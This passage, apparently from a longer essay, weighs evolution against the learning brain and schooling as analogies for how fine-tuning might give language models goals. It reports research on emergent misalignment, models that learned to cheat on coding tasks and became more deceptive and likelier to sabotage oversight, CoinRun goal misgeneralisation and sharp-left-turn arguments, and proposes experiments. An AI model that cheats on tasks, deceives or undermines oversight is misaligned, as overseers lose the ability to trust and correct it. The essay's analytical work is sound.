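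Other experiments show models learning new combinations. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and arrangements of steps they had not seen. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and one with 30 billion reached 78%, versus 58%.

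*OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved separate mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new kind of strategy. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that rewards create abilities only when combined with something that widens what a model can reach, such as search, tools or new information.

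I think these results show that reinforcement learning can add abilities, at least in the ordinary sense that a model can afterwards do something it couldn't do in practice before. This doesn't count against reuse, because in Anderson's theory new abilities come from new combinations of old circuits, and the clearest successes here are new combinations of skills the models already had.

### Does any of this show a goal?

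A goal should affect behaviour reliably and across varied situations. Emergent misalignment does appear across varied situations, since training on one subject changes answers on many others, but it is inconsistent. Even in the worst case in Vetter and colleagues' experiments, only about a third of a fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, although the researchers had chosen the questions to elicit misalignment.

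A more serious problem is that the main tests score single answers. They can show that a model recommends a Ponzi scheme, but not whether it would try to start one or keep trying if its first attempt were blocked. The tests therefore can't distinguish a persistent aim from a habit of answering like a villain.

The bad answers also vary in ways that look more like several unpleasant characters than a single new goal. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. In Gemma 2, the three strongest features produced fantasies of world domination, rigid rules about gender and calls for mass mobilisation.

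Wang and colleagues' experiment with models trained to cheat on real coding tasks comes closer to showing a goal. These models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they were more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, behaviors that usually have an aim in people. In a model, they could be separate habits learned from cheating, and the results don't identify an outcome that they serve.

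The original behaviour also seems to survive fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and reduced its misalignment almost to zero by training it on only 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it was unrelated to code. So little training is unlikely to have rebuilt a helpful assistant from scratch, so the misaligned character had probably outweighed the original one without erasing it.

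A model that imitates a character could still take on that character's goals. A villain in a novel keeps pursuing power after setbacks, so a model that imitates him well has to work out what he would do when his first plan fails. To test this, researchers could give a misaligned model long tasks with real choices and block the first harmful route it takes. If it kept finding new routes to the same outcome from different starting points, that would be good evidence that fine-tuning had given it a goal.

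## Evolution or the learning brain as the model for acquired goals

Tests that score single answers can't show whether fine-tuning has given a language model a goal, so much of the debate about the goals of future AI systems relies on analogy, usually to human evolution. Some critics think a closer analogy is a human brain learning within one lifetime, which is the kind of learning neuronal recycling describes.

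### The argument from evolution

The argument starts from natural selection, which favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, either through their carriers' children or through relatives their carriers helped. Biologists call success at this inclusive genetic fitness. People nevertheless came to want other things, such as tasty food, sex and the company of those they love. The usual example is contraception, which people often use to have sex without reproducing. The next premise is that training a network is a similar search, adjusting a system until it scores well. The conclusion is that a trained network may also end up with goals other than the one its developers trained it for.

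Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the argument its technical vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call gradient descent a base optimizer because it searches for weights that lower the error. It might produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, and they call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Inner alignment is the problem of making the network's objective match the base optimizer's. A network that classifies images generally doesn't search for anything, so it has no objective of its own in this sense.

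Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell the argument as a story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *IABIED Book Review* (2026), two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One expects people to eat only nourishing food and to have sex only to have children. The other correctly expects a collection of drives that merely tended to go with reproduction. For example, people now eat sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories.

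The review gives two reasons why a search might select such substitutes. The training data may not distinguish the intended goal from others, and a simpler goal may be easier to find. Both could apply to a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a network to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the network still went to the end and rarely got the coin. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training. Even if the coin had been elsewhere in 1% of training levels, a network that always ran to the end would have earned about 99% of the reward.

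Even without an analogy to evolution, the CoinRun experiment supports the modest conclusion that training can produce something other than what developers intended. It is less clear that the network had a goal, since it may just have learned a habit of running right.

Soares (2022) draws a stronger conclusion in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicts that an AI system's abilities will at some point generalise far beyond the situations it trained in, but its good behaviour will not. He calls this the sharp left turn and compares it to human evolution. Our ape ancestors could not reason about fitness and ate because they were hungry. Humans can reason about fitness, but they used their reasoning to invent condoms and still fight anyone who tries to take away their good food.

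Soares expects systems to gain abilities without gaining the goals their makers intended, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, whereas nothing comparable pulls a system towards its makers' preferences. Yudkowsky's explanation, quoted in Byrnes (2025), *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, is that reality corrects false beliefs but not misplaced wants. In the model of choice, a system with the wrong P(o|a) misjudges what its actions lead to, so it fails at tasks and training can correct it, while a system with the wrong U(o) wants the wrong outcomes but can still do well on everything its trainers check. Evidence that brains learn to read in a predictable way doesn't rebut this argument, because reading errors are errors of skill.

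Soares's version is hard to test. He doesn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, and he admits that people who are sceptical now may remain so until it is too late. He is right that good answers are weak evidence, for the same reason that bad answers don't prove a bad goal. But his argument then depends more on the analogy.

### Changing a genome and changing a mind

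Steven Byrnes rejects the comparison between evolution and training in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. He says the analogy holds only if an outer algorithm searches for an inner one, does most of the design work, and then leaves the inner one to solve problems without it. Evolution meets all three conditions, and the human brains it produced can answer hard questions without further generations of evolution.

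Byrnes expects AGI to fail at least one of these conditions. He prefers to compare evolution with the engineers who write a learning system's code, the genome with that code, a person's lifetime of learning with the system's training, and an adult's way of thinking with the trained system.

Byrnes's argument is about how people will build AGI and depends partly on his expectation that such a system will keep learning while it works, as people do. He allows that the evolution analogy might be reasonable if training instead produced a system that already knew a great deal and could go on working things out alone. Current language models are closer to that kind of system, since they learn most of what they know before release and their weights normally stay fixed in use. But Byrnes also points out that nature has no precedent for such a system. No animal is born with anything like a language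 model's knowledge, so the evolution analogy doesn't fit these models well either.

Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, makes the objection about goals in particular. Evolution never adjusts what a person wants. It changes genes, which set up a way of learning and a system of rewards, and the person's wants then develop through experience. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce a network's behaviour. Pope adds that once we know a person's learning process, rewards and surroundings, the history of selection tells us nothing more about that person's values:

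P(V | B, E, H) = P(V | B, E)

Here V is the person's values, B is the brain's learning process and rewards, E is the surroundings, and H is the history of selection. The equation seems right, but it helps only if we know B. When we don't, H can still be a clue to B.

Evidence about human learning is also easier to get. Billions of people have learned values in different circumstances, and researchers can watch them do so, while humans evolved once, in conditions nobody can observe. In predicting how AGI would turn out, Pope originally gave 60% of the weight to human learning and 4% to evolution. He later moved much of the weight to results from machine learning.

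Pope's most persuasive argument addresses why evolution didn't simply give animals fitness as a goal, a question raised in an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. An animal with that goal would eat fat only as long as fat helped it reproduce, and would never invent condoms. Pope replies that no ancestral human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so nobody could value it more than anyone else did, and selection can't favour a trait that doesn't vary. Selection for caring about fitness therefore didn't fail, because it never had the chance to occur.

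This matters for fine-tuning because a pretrained language model has been trained on text about honesty in thousands of contexts, so it probably has some representation of honesty that further training can strengthen. A network that starts from random weights, as CoinRun agents usually do, has no such concept and is more like the ancestral humans. Pope's argument therefore distinguishes evolution from fine-tuning better than from training in general. In a comment on the post, Oliver Sourbut notes that many people do care about lineage, legacy and descendants, so evolution may have come closer to making fitness a goal than Pope allows.

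Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also disputes the example of contraception. He argues that each generation learns afresh, so ancient and modern humans are separate training runs on different data, rather than one system trained in one environment and deployed in another. The objection is good for learned wants but weaker for the drives behind them. The taste for sugar comes from much the same reward system as it did 100,000 years ago, and sucralose satisfies that taste without providing the energy that made it useful.

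Pope also thinks the sudden rise in human abilities had a cause that AI training doesn't share. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one per generation. Most of what an animal learned used to be lost when it died. Once culture let people pass on even one part in 10,000 of their learning, knowledge could grow about 100,000 times as fast as it had through evolution. AI developers don't discard a billion updates for each one they keep, so he doesn't expect a comparable jump. Byrnes (2025) replies that people also judge which ideas make sense and keep building on the good ones, and that an AI system that learned to do this could still change quickly.

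### How much a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which is 2 bits, so the whole genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes. The neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, has more than 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. At one bit each, these synapses would hold 12,500 gigabytes, about 16,000 times as much as the genome.

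Byrnes used this comparison to argue that people learn nearly all their knowledge, then corrected it. Any number of synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store nothing, so counting synapses doesn't measure what a brain has stored. He still thinks the conclusion holds under very conservative assumptions. It probably does for knowledge, but this is less clear for goals, because a few genes that determine what feels good could influence almost everything a person later wants.

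Alex Turner argues for a different limit in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He says the genome can't wire fear directly to the idea of death, because that idea probably won't form in a predictable set of neurons. The problem is the same as trying to find the concept of a tree in a trained network. If he is right, evolution could not hardcode many human values, and people must learn them with the help of simpler signals.

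The visual word form area complicates this argument. People have to learn to recognize words, yet the area that responds to them is within about a centimetre of the same place in most readers. A category that mattered for millions of years, such as faces, might also have a predictable site that genes could connect to a reward. However, precise wiring would need more than a rough location, and the word area's exact position varies from person to person. The concept of death has no known area of its own. Genes might also avoid the problem by attaching fear to whatever neurons respond to a crude template, such as a long, thin, moving shape.

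*The heritability of human values* criticises this family of views from the standpoint of behaviour genetics. Heritability is the share of the variation between people that goes with genetic differences:

h² = V_G / V_P

Heritability is the share of the total variation in a trait that is due to genes (V_G/V_P). If values are heritable, genes influence them, but the genome need not contain them. For example, genes that made someone more sensitive to approval could affect their politics by changing what they learned from other people. A comment on the post estimates that thousands of lines of pseudocode could describe the inborn reward system, whereas an adult's likes and desires would take millions or billions. These numbers are guesses, but they show how a small inherited part and a large learned part could both matter.

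Fine-tuning gives another reason not to judge influence by size. Six thousand examples of bad advice changed GPT-4o's answers on many subjects, though they were a tiny fraction of its training data.

### Is the brain a more reassuring model?

Even if Pope is right that the learning brain is the better comparison, trained networks may not want what their developers intended. Byrnes agrees that evolution differs too much from likely AGI training for us to draw detailed lessons from it, so his 2025 essay replaces it with an imaginary designer called Ev. She builds humans 100,000 years ago with a learning algorithm and a set of rewards, such as pleasure from sugar and pain from injury. She wants them to reproduce well, and she leaves after testing them in Africa.

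When Ev returns today, humans still have her original design but care about tattoos, astrology and video games. Some take drugs to reduce the hunger she gave them. This surprises her even though she designed every reward herself. Her surprise therefore doesn't depend on natural selection being blind, the feature of the evolution analogy that critics attack most often.

Brains also acquire goals that differ from their reward signals. Cocaine produces a powerful reward, but most people who know this don't want to take it. Ordinary learning explains why. A child learns to value the coin that buys sweets, not the activity of dopamine neurons, which the child has never heard of. Similarly, a trained system need not try to seize control of its own reward, which is good news, but developers can't simply infer its goal from the reward they chose.

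Ev was away for 100,000 years, which put her at a large disadvantage compared with AI developers. Developers can test a system before release, look inside it and correct it while it works. Byrnes accepts that supervision makes a considerable difference, but he doubts that testing beforehand is enough, because a system that keeps learning will meet options its testers never imagined.

In the discussion of Pope's 2022 post, Nora Belrose draws a more hopeful lesson from evolution itself. She argues that human learning aims at things that helped our ancestors reproduce, such as food, sex and cooperation, and that people want those things much as they should. Wei Dai answers that evolution seems to have lowered the target until it was easy to hit, and that it had millions or billions of attempts, with little risk that any one failure would cause a global catastrophe. Belrose replies that food,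 sex and love give people frequent feedback during their lives, while fitness gives hardly any. Evolution gave people values that are easy to learn, which suggests to her that alignment should be easy.

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace argue that evolution did rather well, since people still have children and their descendants may spread through the universe. But people in most countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to replace themselves. Byrnes thinks the question of whether evolution succeeded has no answer, because it depends on which purpose we read into evolution. For example, anyone can make up an answer to whether a personified evolution would be pleased if people replaced their DNA with something better.

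*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution has no goals. That is true, but gradient descent has none either. The evolution argument requires only a search that keeps some variants and discards others, and a product whose goals differ from the criterion used to select it.

Beren Millidge reverses Soares's prediction and expects good motives to extend further than abilities. Knowing what people want is generally easier than knowing how to bring it about. Someone with no idea how to make a deadly plague can still firmly oppose making one. An AI system that shared this attitude could apply it to abilities it hadn't yet acquired. Byrnes replies that the attitude also has to survive repeated changes in how the system understands the world. Over history, people have extended their concern for others to strangers, but they have also found new reasons to ignore it.

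*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by the AI company Mechanize, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument isn't rooted in evidence. Their analogy implies that nobody can easily predict what trained systems will want, just as nobody could easily have predicted ice cream or the peacock's tail. Pope's 2023 essay rejects evolution even as an illustration, arguing that we understand why it led to a sharp rise in human abilities and that the cause doesn't apply to AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. I think this objection is fair, because one case can show that something is possible even if its mechanism differs. But it can't show how likely the same outcome is elsewhere, and Soares's conclusion requires that the outcome be very likely.

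A character in *The Standard Analogy*, an invented dialogue, admits that gradient descent and natural selection differ but says the differences don't affect the lessons he draws. He is right if the lesson is only that a search can produce a mind that wants something other than what the search selected for, since none of Pope's objections refute that. But they do refute the stronger claim that training will produce alien goals whatever the network has already learned.

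### Fine-tuning as schooling

A commenter on Soares's post asked whether raising a child counts as a real example of intelligence being developed. Pope and Byrnes compare human learning with training in general. I extend their argument, and Dehaene and Cohen's hypothesis, by comparing fine-tuning with schooling.

A few hours of lessons a day adapt some of a six-year-old's existing brain circuits to letters and digits. Fine-tuning likewise adapts what a network learned in pretraining, using far fewer examples than pretraining did. On this view, we should look for the origin of a fine-tuned model's goals in what it learned before fine-tuning.

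| | Evolution | Schooling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes, which set up learning and rewards | Connections in one brain | Weights that directly produce behaviour |
| Prior structure | The inherited design of earlier generations | Circuits for objects, speech and quantity, along with existing wants | Abilities, concepts and characters from pretraining |
| Information per update | About 1 bit per generation in a simple model | Unknown, but a teacher can supply the right answer | At most 1 bit from a pass-or-fail score, often hundreds from a written answer |
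| Source of the signal | Survival and reproduction | Teachers and the child's own rewards | Examples or scores that developers choose |
| Loss of old functions | Possible over many generations | Little or none for faces, uncertain for limbs | Sometimes severe, though brief retraining can restore old behaviour |
| Skill or goal | Both | Mostly skills | Skills and manners of behaving, with goals unproven |

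The figures for information need some explanation. If half of all offspring survive to breed, survival tells us log₂ 2 = 1 bit about each survivor's genes. Sexual reproduction can let a population gain more than this, because it recombines good genes from different parents. A pass-or-fail score that succeeds with probability p carries on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail score carries an average of 1 bit when the probability of passing, p, is 0.5 and only 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. A written answer of 200 tokens carries 200 × log₂ 4 = 400 bits if the model had given each token a probability of one in four. Reinforcement learning from simple scores is therefore closer to evolution than supervised fine-tuning is in how little information its feedback carries. However, reinforcement learning changes the weights that produced the answer, while evolution changes a plan for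 growing a new network.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes an analogy that falls between evolution and schooling. A breeder chooses animals for what they do, much as a developer chooses which answers to reward, so breeding has the deliberate selection that evolution lacks. But a breeder still changes an animal's wants through its genes, so Pope's main objection still applies.

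Schooling has its own faults as a model. A teacher can't rewrite a child's brain directly and has to work with the reward system the child was born with. Pope made a related point when a commenter imagined raising a snake with human intelligence among people. He said the snake would probably come to value very different things because its rewards would differ. A language model has no hunger or fear of its own, as far as anyone knows, so whatever it learned from human writing has to stand in for them in the analogy. Pretraining also happens by gradient descent and is more like a child's first five years than like evolution.

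The largest fault in the schooling analogy is that schools mostly teach skills. Professional training may be a better model for goals, since a medical school hopes its students will come to care about patients as well as learn to treat them. Even then, a student who works hard for good grades may care about medicine, the grades or a parent's approval, and all three motives can produce the same exam results for years. Schooling therefore has the same problem as CoinRun. Using it as the model instead of evolution doesn't remove the problem, though the likely unintended goals are more familiar.

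### Which goals training can reach, and how fast

*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* asks whether the evolution analogy has ever predicted anything besides doom. Among other things, it suggests that attackers usually win the arms race over adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a network), and that evolution is full of arms races. People usually notice parallels like this after the results are in. A fairer test would derive different predictions from evolution and from schooling before anyone runs the experiment.

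Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* offers a useful starting point. It treats the outcome of training as the product of two things. Training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the resulting behaviour causes its own selection, and the network also has implicit priors that make some patterns likelier than others. A simple way to write this for a goal g after n rounds of training is

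Pₙ(g) ∝ P₀(g) × S(g)ⁿ

P₀(g) is the prior probability of the goal, and S(g) is how strongly each round favours the behaviour that goal produces. Bayes' rule and selection among a fixed set of types in a population both have this form, but gradient descent follows it only loosely.

Suppose an intended goal's S value is 1.1 times its rival's in every round. If the prior odds are 10 to 1 against the intended goal, the odds become even after ln 10 / ln 1.1, or about 24 rounds. At 1,000 to 1 this takes about 72 rounds, and at a million to 1 about 145. If the two goals always have the same S value, training never changes the odds. If the intended goal's prior is zero, no amount of reward can raise its probability.

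In evolution, mutation keeps adding new candidates, so a long enough search can find goals that were nowhere in the original population. If training works the same way, we should expect it to reach almost any goal that scores well, including strange substitutes that no human has ever had. The time needed would depend mainly on the advantage each step gives, and separate runs might settle on different goals because different chance events came first.

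The recycling version emphasises P₀. Training should quickly reach goals that the pretrained network can already represent and pursue on some character's behalf, and should have difficulty reaching others. Unintended goals would usually be recognisable, such as a villain's desire for power or a flatterer's desire for approval. Separate runs from the same base model should tend to produce similar goals, while models pretrained on different text should acquire different ones even if their fine-tuning was identical. The old goals should also survive in some form and return after little retraining, as hunger strikers eat again when their demands are met.

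Results from short fine-tuning fit the second set of predictions better, since emergent misalignment seems to draw on features the model already had and is quick to reverse. But nobody has shown that this training changed the model's goals as well as its answers. The training was also brief and started from a very large pretrained model, conditions in which the prior should matter most. With far more reinforcement learning, Sⁿ could outweigh even a strong prior, and training might find combinations that human writing never described, so the two models may each be right about a different amount of training.

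Familiar goals aren't necessarily safe, either. Human writing contains tyrants, fraudsters and fanatics. A system could learn a tyrant's aims quickly because they are familiar, and it would be dangerous if it pursued them reliably. The recycling version makes the risks easier to list in advance, but it doesn't make them small.

### Experiments that would separate the two

The most informative experiment would measure a goal's distance before training, as the scatterplot study did by naming an older circuit in advance. Researchers could describe twenty goals and estimate how readily a base model pursues each when it plays a suitable character. They could reward each goal equally in the same simulated world and record how much training the model needed before it kept pursuing that goal around obstacles. The recycling version predicts that distant goals will take much longer. The evolution analogy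 predicts a weaker relation between distance and training time once the researchers adjust for how hard each goal is to achieve. They need this adjustment because a model might fail at a goal it had fully acquired if it lacked the skill.

A second experiment would change the prior and keep the reward fixed. Researchers could pretrain two small models on text that differed only in its stories about, say, misers. Both models would then play a trading game in which collecting coins and helping customers always earned the same reward. If the recycling version is right, the model trained on the miser stories should collect coins more often once the researchers separate the two outcomes. If the models behaved alike, training in the game would matter more than the pretraining text. Repeating the experiment from many random starts would also show whether separate runs agree.

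To find out whether long training behaves more like evolution, researchers could save copies of a model throughout reinforcement learning and, in each copy, suppress the base-model features that first controlled the new goal. If suppression weakened the goal early in training but gradually lost that effect, the model would have built a mechanism for the goal that no longer depended on those features. Researchers could also try to restore the original goal in each copy, drawing examples from the same small set and counting how many each copy needs. A steady rise in that number would suggest that the new goal was replacing the old one rather than merely outweighing it.
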